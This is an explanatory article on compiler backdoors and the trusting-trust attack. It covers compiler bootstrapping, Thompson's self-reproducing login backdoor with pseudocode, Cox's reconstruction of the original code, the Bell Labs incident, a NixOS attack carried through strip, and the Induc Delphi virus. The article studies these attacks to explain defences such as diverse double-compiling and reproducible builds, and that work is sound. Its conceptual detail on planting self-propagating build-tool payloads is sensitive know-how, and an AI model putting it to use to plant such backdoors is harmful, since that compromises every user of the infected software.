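# Compiler backdoors, the trusting-trust attack and diverse double-compiling

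## How compilers are built from earlier compilers

A compiler translates source code, the text programmers write, into the machine code a computer runs. A compiler backdoor is malicious code that a tampered compiler inserts into the programs it translates, even though it doesn't appear in their source code. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the worst case famous. In this case, now called the trusting-trust attack, the compiler also inserts the backdoor into each new copy of itself, so the backdoor survives even when all the source code is clean. The best-known defence, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check the first. Both the attack and the defences depend on the fact that people build compilers with other compilers.

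### From source code to binary

Programmers write and read source code, which is text in a language such as C. A processor cannot run this text, only a binary (or executable), which is a file of machine instructions encoded as numbers. People can read binaries slowly with special tools, but hardly anyone does this for a sizable program. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, considered checking a compiler's binary against its source by hand but ruled it out because compilers are too large and complex and change too fast.

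Several programs share the work of translation. The manual of GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, which most Linux systems use, divides it into as many as four stages, always in the same order. Preprocessing inserts shared files and expands abbreviations, and its output is still C. Compilation proper turns that C into assembly language, which has roughly one line of text per machine instruction. The assembler converts each assembly file into an object file, which contains machine code but leaves references to other files unresolved. To produce a binary that runs, the linker then combines the object files, moves their data into place and resolves those references, as GNU Binutils' *LD* describes.

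The binary that a compiler produces may not be the file that users receive. Many builds finish with a tool called strip, which deletes the names of functions and variables from a binary. Debuggers need those names, but the program runs without them. According to its GNU manual page, *strip(1)*, strip normally modifies the original file rather than a copy. It therefore has write access to finished machine code, though it never reads source code. On NixOS, a Linux distribution, the standard build procedure runs strip by default on the binaries of every package (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*).

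A toolchain consists of a compiler, an assembler, a linker and helpers like strip. Each tool is itself a binary that somebody had to build.

### A compiler that needs a compiler

Most general-purpose compilers are self-hosting, which means their source is in the language they compile. Building a C compiler written in C therefore requires a working C compiler, either an earlier copy of the same compiler or another C compiler. Early Unix distribution tapes carried the C compiler as both source and a binary, and users compiled the source with the binary, as Warren Toomey recalled in an exchange that Parish (2005) quotes.

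As a compiler develops, its source tends to need a more capable compiler to build it. When Thompson was writing a compiler for B, the language that came before C, each new feature made the compiler so big that it barely fitted in memory. Thompson then rewrote the compiler to use the new feature, which made it smaller again. *The Development of the C Language* (Ritchie, 1993) describes the rewriting as a way to save memory, but it also meant that a copy of the compiler from before the new feature could no longer build the new source. GCC has gone through a similar change on a larger scale. According to the developers of Guix, a package manager and Linux distribution, version 4.7.4 is the last release that a plain C compiler can build. Later releases need a compiler for C++, which is a bigger and more complicated language.

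For C, the record is good enough to trace the chain of earlier compilers most of the way back to its start. Lecture slides from Imperial College London cover the modern part of the chain, in which Clang, one of today's two main free C compilers, goes back to GCC, GCC to AT&T's Portable C Compiler, and that compiler to the one by Dennis Ritchie, who designed C at Bell Labs.

Ritchie also built on an earlier compiler. In 1971 he began adding types to B and rewrote its compiler to produce machine instructions for the PDP-11 minicomputer. He called the result NB, for "new B", and it soon turned into C. The B compiler was by then written in B. Thompson had earlier written it in TMG, a language for writing compilers, which a colleague, Doug McIlroy, had brought to the PDP-7, an older and smaller machine. McIlroy wrote TMG first in assembly language and then in TMG itself, as Ritchie (2002) explained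 in *bringing up the fist C compiler*, a message to a Unix mailing list.

That leaves the PDP-7's assembler, which Thompson wrote himself. The machine had 8K words of memory and no software he could use, so he wrote his first programs for it on a General Electric GE-635 mainframe, using macros that made the mainframe's assembler accept PDP-7 code. Another program turned the output into paper tape, and people carried the tapes to the PDP-7. They did this until the PDP-7 had a primitive kernel, an editor, a command shell and an assembler of its own, after which programs could be developed on it without the mainframe.

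The written record goes back about as far as the paper tape, though the chain itself goes back further, since the mainframe's assembler was also a binary with a history. Each of these old binaries helped produce the next, although none of them is on a modern computer and nothing in Clang's source code refers to them.

### Rebuilding, and the usual check

To describe such chains, X(S) will stand for the binary that compiler binary X produces from source code S. Wheeler writes this as c(s, x). If S is the source of a text editor, X(S) is a text editor, but if S is the source of a compiler, X(S) is itself a compiler and can take the place of X in the next step.

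In an ordinary upgrade, the compiler already on the machine, X, compiles the source of the new version, S. The resulting compiler, X(S), applies all the new optimisations to the programs it compiles, but its own code lacks them because it was compiled by X. Compiling S again with X(S) produces (X(S))(S), a copy of the new version whose own code has the new optimisations.

GCC goes one step further. By default it builds itself three times, as GCC's *Makefile Targets* sets out. If N is the "native" compiler that happens to be on the machine, the steps are:

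```
stage 1 = N(S)
stage 2 = (stage 1)(S)
stage 3 = (stage 2)(S)
```

The build then compares stage 2 with stage 3, which should be identical. N might be Clang or a ten-year-old GCC, and two compilers rarely choose the same instructions for the same source, so the bytes of stage 1 depend on N, but its behavior should not. Wheeler's example is a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two good compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. A compiler is also a program, with machine code as its output. Stage 1 and stage 2 are both compiled from S, so they should behave the same way. Stage 1 compiles S to produce stage 2, and stage 2 compiles S to produce stage 3, so the two outputs should have the same bytes.

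A mismatch normally means that stage 2 has compiled GCC wrongly, which the installation guide for GCC treats as a potentially serious bug. (In the usual configuration the build compares stage 2 with *stripped* stage 3 files, so the check depends on strip as well.)

Wheeler quotes the theorem behind the test from Wolfgang Goerigk, who credited the test to a 1986 textbook by Niklaus Wirth. Under this theorem, stage 2 equals stage 3 if N is correct, S and stage 1 are correct and deterministic, every compilation finishes and the hardware works. But a match does not prove that the compiler is correct, most simply because the test only exercises the language features that the compiler's own source uses. The test can also pass when N is malicious. If N adds code to every compiler it builds, and that code makes each new compiler do the same, then stages 2 and 3 both contain the addition and the comparison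 finds no difference.

### Bootstrapping and seeds

An operating system, like a compiler, is built with tools that must themselves be built. To build any package, a Linux distribution needs a compiler, a linker, a C library, a shell and a few dozen small utilities, all of which are also packages. Bootstrapping solves this problem by starting from a small set of existing binaries and building the toolchain in stages, each with the tools from the stage before. The starting binaries, which the process does not build, are called the seed.

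According to Malka, Sharma and colleagues, the NixOS seed holds about twenty programs, including a C compiler, the linker and related tools, the C library and a shell. The build makes some tools more than once so that no finished program refers to anything in the seed when it runs. The system would still work if the seed were deleted, but deleting it would not change the contents of the tools it was used to build, directly or indirectly.

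Until 2019, the binary seed for Guix was about 250 megabytes, and Guix's developers described it as "practically non-auditable". They estimated Debian's at about 550 megabytes. Guix has since replaced the bottom of its bootstrap chain with a 357-byte program.

### Comparing binaries bit for bit

The check on GCC worked by comparing files, as do most defences against tampered tools. Two binaries count as the same only if every bit matches. The test has to be this strict because no general method can decide whether two different binaries behave alike, whereas a computer can quickly check whether two files are identical. A cryptographic hash function reduces a file of any length to a short string, such as the 64 characters SHA-256 produces. The function is designed to make finding two different files with the same hash infeasible, so people in different places can compare their binaries by comparing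 the hashes.

This only helps if honest builds of the same source come out the same. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the specified outputs bit for bit. The software's distributors decide which features of the environment matter. These usually include tool versions, compiler options and some system settings.

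Many builds fail this standard for mundane reasons. Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps* ranks time as the largest source of trouble. C has a built-in macro that inserts the compilation date into the program, and archive formats record when each file last changed. File paths also cause differences. Another C macro inserts the source file's name, which can include its directory, so the same build can differ between two users' home directories. The order of files can vary too, because Unix does not specify the order in which a system lists a directory's contents. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, give the example of PikePDF, a library whose build linked its parts in whatever order the disk returned them. They also found builds that depended on which of several parallel tasks finished first, or that copied leftover contents of memory into the output.

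The Linux kernel has several of these. According to *Reproducible builds* in the kernel documentation, it records the build time, the user's name and the machine's name by default, and its debugging data may contain full file paths. One optional setting signs the kernel's modules with a new random key for each build, so that difference is deliberate.

Most of the remedies are simple. Build tools can take the date from an agreed variable, SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, instead of the clock; GCC has options that shorten paths; a build script can sort its list of files. Applying these fixes to tens of thousands of packages, and keeping them applied, takes more work. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) repeated 709,816 builds from the package collection behind NixOS, taken from 17 snapshots between 2017 and 2023, and compared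 the results with the original binaries. Except during a drop in 2020, between 69 and 91 per cent matched exactly, and the share rose over time. The drop came from a single update to pip, the Python installer, which cut the share of reproducible Python packages to 6 per cent. Embedded dates appeared in about 15 per cent of the mismatched packages they analysed. The four causes they could detect automatically together accounted for only a fifth, so most of the differences remain undiagnosed.

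Debian has pushed hardest for reproducible packages. Its testers build every package twice under conditions as different as they can arrange, with the second machine's clock set 18 months ahead, and by 2021 over 95 per cent of packages came out the same both times. In May 2026 the release team made this a rule, and Gevers (2026) wrote in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now holds back new packages that can't be reproduced and existing packages that become less reproducible. In a follow-up, Gevers allowed for exceptions on request.

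Reproducible builds are good at exposing a compromised *builder*. If ten organisations compile the same source and one of them has an intruder on its build machine, its hash will differ from the other nine. But the definition of a reproducible build holds the toolchain fixed, so ten builders who use the same compiler binary X will all get the same X(S), whatever X does to S. Rebuilding the compiler itself has the same limitation. Wheeler recommends doing so to confirm that the stated source and tools produce the binary in question, but warns that a corrupted compiler can pass this check by reproducing itself exactly, corruption included.

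Wheeler says a binary corresponds to its source when it always behaves as the source specifies, provided that the machine it runs on behaves correctly. Suppose people have read every line of a compiler's source, S, and found it clean. Their binary, X(S), was made by compiling S with another compiler, X, which was itself built with an earlier compiler, and that one with an earlier one still. Reading S is therefore not enough to tell them whether the binary corresponds to it.

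## How the self-reproducing backdoor works

Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, gave the first public description of an attack that exploits this gap between a compiler's source and its binary. They were US Air Force officers looking for weaknesses in Multics, a time-sharing operating system that the Air Force used at the Pentagon. They called a backdoor a "trap door". Anyone who reads only the source cannot see a trap door in the system's binaries, but recompiling the system removes it. Karger and Schell (2002) recalled in *Thirty Years Later* that the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell, the manufacturer, to deliver the source code so that the system could be recompiled to remove trap doors.

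In Multics, an attacker could put a trap door in the PL/I compiler that would survive recompilation. Most of ring 0, the innermost and most privileged part of the system, was written in PL/I. The altered compiler could add a trap door whenever it compiled a ring 0 module and leave the added code out of the listing it printed for programmers. Because the compiler was also written in PL/I, it could insert the same alteration into the new compiler whenever somebody recompiled it. An attacker could do the same with an assembler.

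Karger and Schell thought this would take detailed knowledge of the compiler and perhaps five times the cost of their other penetrations, which they put at under $4,000. They wrote that even costs several hundred times higher would be "nominal to a foreign agent". They didn't build a compiler trap door, but they planted a simpler, harmless trap door in the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon with the rest of its software. They hinted in their report that it existed, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

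### Thompson's three stages

Ken Thompson read about the idea and built it. He described it in his Turing Award lecture, given in October 1983 and published as Thompson (1984), *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. By then he could no longer find the report, so he cited it as an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers to help identify it. Karger and Schell gave him a new copy, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

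The lecture has three stages, starting with a program that prints its own source code. This looks impossible at first, because a print statement that contained the whole program would have to contain itself as well. The trick is to store the text of the program once, as a string, and use the string twice. Cox (2023), in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, gives an example in Python:

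```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The string `s` is a template for the whole line, with a gap at `%r`. The expression `s%s` fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and turns `%%` into `%`. The output is the line above, character for character.

Thompson's self-reproducing program was in C and much longer, but he needed only two of its properties: another program can easily write it, and it can contain any amount of extra material, which it reproduces along with the rest. His example reproduces even its comment.

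In the second stage, Thompson showed that a compiler's binary can contain information that is no longer in its source. In C, the characters `\n` inside a string stand for a new line, which is character 10 in ASCII. The compiler's code for this amounts to "after a backslash and an n, return `'\n'`". The number 10 appears nowhere in that source, but the compiler's binary contains it and copies it into the next binary when it compiles this line.

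Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v`, the escape sequence for a vertical tab. Writing "after a backslash and a v, return `'\v'`" won't work, because the existing binary rejects `\v` as an error. The programmer first has to write the character's numeric code, 11. After installing a compiler built from that source, the programmer can replace the 11 with `'\v'`, so the number no longer appears in the source. Thompson said this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

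This is ordinary and harmless, but the same process could hide a mistake. If the programmer had typed 12 by mistake and then replaced it with `'\v'`, every later compiler would translate `\v` as 12. Nobody could find the error by reading the final source, which is the same with or without the mistake.

In his third stage, Thompson deliberately added two pieces of code to the compiler's source. The first looked for a pattern in login, the program that checks passwords, and compiled it so that it accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this code, so the second piece looked for the source of the compiler itself and inserted both pieces during compilation. It could do this because it contained a self-printing program. Thompson compiled the modified source once with the normal compiler, installed the result as the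 official compiler and deleted both pieces from the source. From then on, whenever the installed compiler compiled the clean source, the resulting compiler also contained both pieces.

In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2010) uses "trigger" for the condition under which a tampered compiler acts and "payload" for the malicious code. The attack needs at least two triggers, one to give the attacker something of value, such as a way past the login program, and another to carry the attack into the next compiler.

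### One source, two binaries

A toy compiler makes the logic easier to check. Its clean source, S, is:

```
compile(text):
    return translate(text)
```

Here `translate` stands for the thousands of lines that do the real work of turning source into machine code. The attacker's source, T, has the same `translate` and adds two triggers:

```
compile(text):
    if text contains "check_password":
        text = text with a master password added
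    if text contains "compile(text):":
        text = own_source()
    return translate(text)
```

The function `own_source` uses the self-printing trick to return the full text of T. Let C be the honest binary. It compiles its own source into itself, so C(S) = C. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker compiles T with C. Since C has no triggers, it translates T as written. Call the result B, so that C(T) = B.
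2. The attacker installs B in place of C and deletes T. The only source left is S.
3. Somebody compiles S with B. The text of S contains `compile(text):`, so B swaps S for T and translates that instead. The translation of T is B, so B(S) = B.

The two compilers give different results only where the attacker wants them to:

| Source | Compiled with C | Compiled with B |
|---|---|---|
| S, the compiler | C | B |
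| L, the login program | honest login program | login program with a master password |
| P, any other program | C(P) | C(P) |

No one can tell which binary they have by reading S, because S is the source of both. Rebuilding the compiler with itself doesn't help either. That only checks whether X(S) = X, and C and B both satisfy this equation, just as 0 and 1 both satisfy x² = x. Many other binaries satisfy it too, since each choice of password or target program gives a different binary that reproduces itself from S. GCC's three-stage build also succeeds if it starts with B, since all three stages are then B.

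Testing the compiler on ordinary programs won't help much, as the last row of the table shows. Anyone with a copy of C could see that B doesn't match it, but the victim has only B and S, and compiling S with B gives B again. To break this circle, the victim needs a compiler that didn't come from B, which is the idea behind diverse double-compiling.

### Thompson's own code

The published lecture only outlined the attack. At a Linux conference in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked for it. Russ Cox, who worked on the programming language Go, asked for it that September. He then published the code with notes and ran it on an emulator of the Sixth Edition of Unix. The file is called `nih.a`, short for "not invented here". An older copy had gone unnoticed on tapes that Dennis Ritchie gave to a Unix archive in 1997. Its timestamps show that Thompson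 had finished the code by June 1975.

The backdoor consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. It edits the program's source text, which surprised Cox, who had imagined that it would work on the compiler's internal representation of the program. After reading each line of input, the compiler calls a function named `codenih`, which checks whether to change that line.

For the login program, `codenih` looks for `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, the line that encrypts the password the user typed. It appends a few statements that make the program accept the password "codenih" for any existing account. For the compiler's own file, `cc.c`, it looks for three lines in order and counts how many it has found:

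| Line in `cc.c` | What `codenih` does |
|---|---|
| `av[4] = "-P";` | notes that this is probably the compiler |
| `while(getline()) {` | adds a call to `codenih` inside the loop that reads input |
| `fflush(obuf);` | adds a call to a second function, `repronih` |

The counter is there because a line like `while(getline()) {` might easily occur in some other program.

The second function, `repronih`, is the self-printing program. When the compiler reaches the end of `cc.c`, `repronih` writes out the source of both functions, so that the new compiler has the code its added calls refer to. It uses an array that holds the text of the file as a list of numbers, and goes through the array several times, printing some parts as text and others as numbers. The script fills this array the first time.

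The C compiler had an option that printed the source after preprocessing, which would have shown the added lines. To avoid this, Thompson made `codenih` do nothing when that option was on.

Cox made the changes by hand in a copy of `cc.c`, then compiled the original and the altered copy with the honest compiler. The honest binary was 10,724 bytes long and the tampered one 12,918. When he compiled the clean `cc.c` with each of them, each produced a file of its own size. The tampered compiler's output differed from the tampered compiler itself in six bytes, because the binary includes the name of its source file and Cox had called the altered copy `ccevil.c`. When he used that output to compile the clean `cc.c` again, the new file was identical to it, so B(S) = B held exactly on this real compiler.

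He then installed the tampered compiler and used it to rebuild the compiler and then the login program, both from clean source. The password "codenih" let him log in as root, the account with full control of the machine.

Cox also wrote a version for the current Go compiler, which again changes the source text as the compiler reads it. A program that should have printed "hello, world" printed "backdoored!" instead, and still did after Cox restored the clean source and rebuilt the compiler from it. The attack therefore doesn't depend on anything peculiar to 1970s compilers.

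### What happened at Bell Labs

Thompson tried the backdoor on another group at Bell Labs, and accounts of the outcome conflict. Wheeler wrote in his 2005 paper that "the attack was never detected". According to him, Thompson had also tampered with the disassembler, a tool that displays machine code in readable form, to hide the attack. *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, repeated the story that the victims noticed nothing even when they disassembled the binaries.

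People who were at Bell Labs remember the backdoor differently. The earliest accounts are two messages from November 1982, before the lecture, which Plotnick (1983) reposted a year later in *Need trojan horse info*. In one, Ritchie wrote that the backdoor lasted for several months on another system at the Labs, until someone copied a binary from a different machine. He promised that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained it, though he admitted to "considerable temptation", since the National Security Agency was acquiring Unix at about that time.

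The other message came from John Mashey, who had used one of the affected systems at the Programmer's Workbench group (PWB) in Piscataway. He wrote that PWB would never have found the backdoor if Thompson hadn't put the extra code in a separate function, whose name was in the binary's list of names but nowhere in the source. Mashey doubted that anyone would have worked out what had happened if Thompson hadn't also left his files lying around on the research machine. He added that an old C compiler often couldn't compile Ritchie's newest source, so PWB always had to take a new binary with the source, which made the backdoor much easier to plant.

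More recollections appeared in 2021 in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a thread on a Unix history mailing list. Thompson (2021) wrote that the compiler grew by one byte when PWB recompiled it, and by another byte the next time. He said the extra byte was his own bug. PWB's programmers "played with it" until they broke the self-copying part, and he wasn't sure they ever realised what was happening. Linderman (2021) recalled that Larry Wehr had run `nm`, a tool that lists the names in a binary, possibly because of the extra byte, and had found a subroutine that wasn't in the source. Doug McIlroy remembered that PWB had taken the compiler on its own initiative, after someone there noticed an experimental version on the research machine.

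Sources disagree about who the victims were. CNCF's *"Unix Support Group" event*, a page by an open-source software foundation, names the Unix Support Group and says the bait was a new feature incompatible with older versions. Cox compared many tellings and concluded that the victim was PWB. He also rejected a rumour that the tampered login program had reached BBN, a company outside Bell Labs, where someone supposedly used it to log in as "kt". Thompson told him this was impossible, and the code accepts its password only for existing accounts.

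Most of the first-hand accounts are consistent. The compiler kept growing, someone examined it and found an unexplained name, and PWB ended up with a clean compiler, either by breaking the copying or by fetching a binary from elsewhere. The accounts differ on whether anyone at PWB recognised an attack at the time. Thompson was unsure in 2021 but said in 2023 that they hadn't, while Mashey implies in his message that they did find out, with help from files Thompson had left around. Mashey's account probably deserves more weight, because he was one of the people targeted and wrote about seven years after the events, whereas Thompson's 2023 statement came 46 years after them.

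"Never detected" is too strong, and Wheeler has since corrected it. He writes in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that there is no evidence that anyone detected the backdoor as an attack, but that it eventually failed because of the bug. The story about the disassembler looks doubtful too. The code that Cox published changes only the login program and the compiler, and Thompson can't have hidden the backdoor very thoroughly if `nm` listed its name. However, Thompson didn't keep the buggy version that PWB had, so nobody can check it.

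Both clues that PWB noticed were avoidable. Running strip on the binary would have removed the function's name. The bug added a zero byte to a string in each generation, so B(S) no longer equaled B, and the buggy backdoor failed the one check that a correct one passes. (Cox points out that Unix rounded binary sizes up to an even number at the time, so the file must have grown by two bytes on every second rebuild.) Wheeler thinks it would be unwise to expect future attackers to make the same mistake, since they can easily run this check before they release anything.

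### The recognition problem

A tampered compiler passes on its backdoor only if its trigger matches the source of the next compiler, and developers often change that source. Suppose S′ is a new version that no longer contains the text the trigger matches. Then B(S′) = C(S′), which has no backdoor, and neither will any compiler built from it. Wheeler calls this susceptibility to failure "fragility".

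The toy compiler is fragile. If a developer renames `text` to `source`, the second trigger stops working. A worse problem is that B replaces the whole of S with T. When the developers add a feature and compile the new version, they get the old compiler back without the feature, and they would notice at once. To survive an upgrade, the payload has to add the backdoor to the new source and leave everything else alone, as Thompson's code does. Compiling the new version, S₂, then produces a new tampered binary, B₂, with both the feature and the backdoor, and B₂(S₂) = B₂.

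Thompson's triggers are still easy to break, because each of the three lines in `cc.c` has to match exactly. If a programmer had renamed `getline` or put an extra space before the bracket, the tampered compiler would have produced a clean one. A change to the third line alone would have been worse for Thompson, because `codenih` would already have added a call to itself, but the compiler would never have written out the function being called. The linker would then have reported a missing function called `codenih`, and a programmer who searched the source for that name would have found nothing.

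A trigger can also match unrelated programs. If the compiler inserts the login payload into one of them, that program may stop working and somebody may investigate. A loose pattern keeps matching after more changes to the source, but it is also more likely to match the wrong program.

Any trigger will either miss some possible rewrites of the compiler or fire on some programs that aren't the compiler, because attackers, like defenders, have no general method for deciding whether two programs behave alike.

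Developers rarely rewrite a whole compiler between releases, though, and Wheeler considers the attack's fragility less useful to defenders than it first appears. An attacker can plant many narrow triggers in different parts of the compiler, and the attack continues as long as one of them works. If a payload misfires, it will often look like a mysterious compiler bug, and programmers may work around it. The attacker may also be able to use backdoors in other programs to get back into the developers' machines and install updated triggers. Each extra trigger, and each visit to install one, adds to the risk of discovery, which is the attacker's main reason for restraint.

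### Thompson's moral

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that no amount of source-level checking would protect anyone from using untrusted code.

His demonstration supports the second claim if checking means reading the source and recompiling it with the same compiler. Someone could read every line of the compiler and the login program, rebuild both with B, and still end up with the backdoor. Writing their own login program wouldn't help either if it contained the line that the trigger matches.

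Creating code "totally" therefore means also creating the compiler and everything else that handles programs. Thompson said he could have targeted an assembler, a loader (the program that places a binary in memory to run it) or the processor's microcode, and he expected such bugs to be harder to detect at lower levels. By this standard, nobody can trust any code. Even Thompson, who wrote the first software for his PDP-7 himself, had to assemble it on a General Electric mainframe.

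The lecture's subtitle makes a milder suggestion, that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. Trustworthy authors rule out a backdoor planted by an author, as Thompson's was, but not one planted by an outsider who breaks in and changes the compiler, which is the case that worried Karger and Schell. Honest authors could then still ship B, because their source is clean and their own rebuilds reproduce B.

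Thompson's demonstration shows that reading the source and rebuilding with the same compiler can't verify that a binary matches its source, but it doesn't rule out every other kind of check. The victim in the lecture has only one compiler and has to use it for everything, including testing the compiler itself. Wheeler removes this assumption by using a second compiler. He sees nothing wrong with relying on other people's work, since everyone has to, and thinks the real problem was that nobody had a practical way to check a binary against its source independently.

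Cox doubts that many attackers would need a trusting-trust attack. Hardly anyone checks that the binaries they download match the published source, and many programmers run code from strangers without reading it, so attackers have much easier options. The attack is therefore a low-priority risk for most users, but it matters more to those who already read their source code and rebuild their own binaries, because neither precaution stops it.

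## Other tools that can carry the attack, and recorded incidents

The other carriers Thompson suggested, such as an assembler or microcode, all translate code or help run it. Malka and colleagues built a trusting-trust attack on NixOS around strip, which instead deletes names from finished binaries. David Maynor had suggested in a 2004 talk that build tools other than the compiler could be the weak link, but he didn't build an attack.

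### One tampered program in the seed

The attacker in this experiment can replace one program in the NixOS seed. Every package's source code and recipe (the file that tells NixOS how to build the package) stay clean. An attacker might replace the program by breaking into the system that produces or publishes the seed, by misusing permission to update the seed, or by persuading the maintainers to accept a new seed.

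Strip is a good target because NixOS runs it on almost every binary, whatever the source language, whereas a tampered C compiler affects only programs in the languages it compiles.

Malka and colleagues added a small piece of machine code, the payload, to the seed's copy of strip and kept the genuine program intact. When an infected program starts, the payload runs first, and then the program runs as usual. If the program's name is strip, the payload also copies itself into the binaries that strip is about to process. In a real attack it might also steal passwords, but the prototype just prints "You've been pwned!". It prints nothing while NixOS is building packages, so the message can't make a build fail.

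The infection passes from one copy of strip to the next. If strip₀ is the tampered copy in the seed, the steps are:

1. NixOS compiles a new copy, strip₁, from clean source. At this point strip₁ is clean.
2. Towards the end of every package build, NixOS runs strip on the new binaries. The copy it runs here is strip₀, which adds the payload to strip₁.
3. A later stage of the bootstrap compiles strip again with the rebuilt toolchain, which produces strip₂. NixOS processes strip₂ with strip₁, so strip₂ gets the payload too.
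4. The last copy becomes part of the standard environment, the set of tools NixOS uses to build all its other packages, and adds the payload to their programs.

Each time, the uncompromised compiler translates the clean source of strip into a clean binary, and the previous strip then alters the result. Checking the compiler therefore won't reveal the attack, and neither will a reproducible build that starts from the same seed.

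### How far the infection reached

To measure the effect, Malka and colleagues built the graphical installer for NixOS from the tampered seed. The installer and everything it needs to run came to 1,199 package outputs and 6.16 gigabytes. They contained 3,799 programs that a user can start, 3,791 of them from the command line, and all but one of those 3,791 printed the message. The exception was Firefox, because its recipe turns strip off. The programs that printed the message included bash, git, curl and sudo, which gives a user administrator's powers, along with programs written in Rust and Go.

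No package failed to build, and NixOS's functional tests for its graphical system all passed. These tests start a virtual machine, operate desktop programs and install NixOS from scratch. The results are good evidence that the payload doesn't break the programs it infects, although a payload that stole data or opened network connections could be detected in more ways.

The prototype infects ordinary programs for x86-64 processors, but not shared libraries, programs for other processors or certain statically linked programs. Malka and colleagues regard these gaps as shortcuts in a research prototype, not limits of the method. Other Linux distributions bootstrap themselves differently and may not run strip by default, so the attack might need changes to work on them.

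The experiment also covered only one run of the bootstrap and didn't test whether the infection could survive a change of seed. If the maintainers replaced the seed with a clean one, new builds would be clean again. The infection would survive only if the new seed were infected too, for instance because the maintainers had made it on an infected system.

The prototype is deliberately easy to spot, since it prints a message and labels its own code in the file. A real attacker could keep the payload mostly dormant, infecting only new copies of strip, perhaps for years, until one of them reached the intended target.

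### Why strip doesn't need to recognise source code

Thompson's backdoor depended on exact lines in the compiler's source, but the tampered strip never reads source code. It adds the same payload to every suitable binary it processes, including the next strip, so it doesn't need to recognise that program. The payload identifies the program it is in by name, and only when that program runs.

Developers could therefore rewrite strip completely without stopping the infection, as long as the program kept its name and NixOS still used the old copy to process the new one. The attack depends on the format of Linux binaries, but that format changes far less often than the source code of any one program.

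The drawback is that the attacker has to infect thousands of programs, and anyone who examines one of them closely may find the payload. A version that infects only new copies of strip would be harder to notice, but it would have to pick them out from the other binaries it processes. The recognition problem therefore returns, though it is easier here because a file's name is much less likely to change than a line of its source.

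### Which other tools could do the same

For a tool to carry this kind of attack, Malka and colleagues require three things:

- The bootstrap trusts and uses an existing copy of the tool before it builds the tool from source.
- An old copy of the tool modifies the newly built copy.
- The new copy later does the same to the copy after it.

They went through the nine standard phases of a NixOS package build, found close to forty tools that the phases call by name, and traced a minimal build to check. These are some of the tools they assessed:

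| Tool | Normal job in a build | Used before it is built | Old copy modifies new copy | New copy does the same later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strip | deletes names from binaries | yes | yes | yes |
| patchelf | changes where a binary looks for its libraries | yes | yes | yes |
| install, cp | copy finished binaries into place | yes | depends on the package | depends on the package |
| make | runs the build commands | yes | no | no |
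| sed, grep, patch | search or edit text | yes | no | no |
| tar, gzip, xz | unpack archives | yes | no | no |
| ln, rm, mkdir | make links, delete files, create directories | yes | no | no |

Patchelf can carry the attack as well as strip can, because NixOS runs it on new binaries at the same point in the build. The tools `install` and `cp` normally only copy files, but a tampered version could change a file while copying it. Whether a build uses them depends on the installation commands that each package's developers wrote. The package that contains `install` uses the old copy of the tool to put the new one in place, so the attack could pass from one to the other.

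A tool marked "no" in the table doesn't rewrite finished binaries as part of its normal job, but it could still carry the attack. A tampered make could run an extra command that changes a binary. A tampered tar could alter source code as it unpacks it, including the source of the next tar, although it would have to recognise that source, as Thompson's compiler did. Malka and colleagues also describe a design in which a new program wraps the genuine tool and imitates it, which would work for any program in the seed. They preferred to add a small payload because it is harder to notice and less likely to break a build. Every tool in the seed is therefore a possible starting point for the attack, which is one argument for making seeds smaller.

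### Infected development tools: Induc and XcodeGhost

Of the known attacks on build systems, the Induc virus of 2009 comes closest to meeting the three conditions. It infected Delphi, a programming system for Windows, by changing one of the libraries that Delphi builds into programs, rather than the compiler itself.

*A short history of Induc*, published on the security company Kaspersky's Securelist site, describes how the virus spread. When an infected program ran, the virus looked for Delphi versions 4 to 7 on the computer. If it found one, it copied the source of a library unit called SysConst, added its own code to the copy and compiled it. It then replaced the original unit with the compiled one and deleted the altered source. From then on, every program that Delphi compiled on that computer contained the virus and could infect Delphi on other computers.

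The virus spread widely but did nothing else. The day after Kaspersky's software began to detect it, Induc was among the 70 most common malicious programs in the company's data. Cluley reports in *W32/Induc-A virus being spread by Delphi software houses* that Sophos, another security company, received more than 3,000 different infected programs in about a day. The virus had reached the AIMP media player, the QIP messaging program, the free CDs that came with computer magazines, and even Trojans designed to steal bank details, whose creators had evidently compiled them with an infected Delphi.

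A Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, identified Induc on 12 August 2009 and sent samples to antivirus companies. Securelist says Induc went undetected for about a year, but the earliest infected files it mentions date from November or December 2008, eight or nine months before Alekseev identified it. Antivirus programs missed Induc because it stole nothing and opened no network connections. Some security companies had even put infected programs on their lists of safe files.

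A developer with an infected SysConst library could write a harmless program, read every line of it and still ship Induc. But rebuilding the library from its clean source would have removed the virus, because Delphi's compiler itself was unmodified. The library would then become infected again only if somebody ran an infected program on that computer. Induc therefore depended on infected programs being run, as ordinary viruses do, and used the compiler only to get into new programs. In a trusting-trust attack, rebuilding the tool is enough to copy the infection.

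Kaspersky's analysts doubted that criminals would adopt the method, since simpler ones were available and any harmful payload would be easier to detect. But two years later, *Win32/Induc.C* (Lipovský, 2011) described a new variant that downloaded other malware, including a password stealer, from addresses hidden in pictures on discussion forums. The variant also infected programs on USB sticks directly, without waiting for someone to compile a program. After compiling its altered library, it restored the library's original source. Lipovský noted that even the first version seemed to draw on Thompson's lecture.

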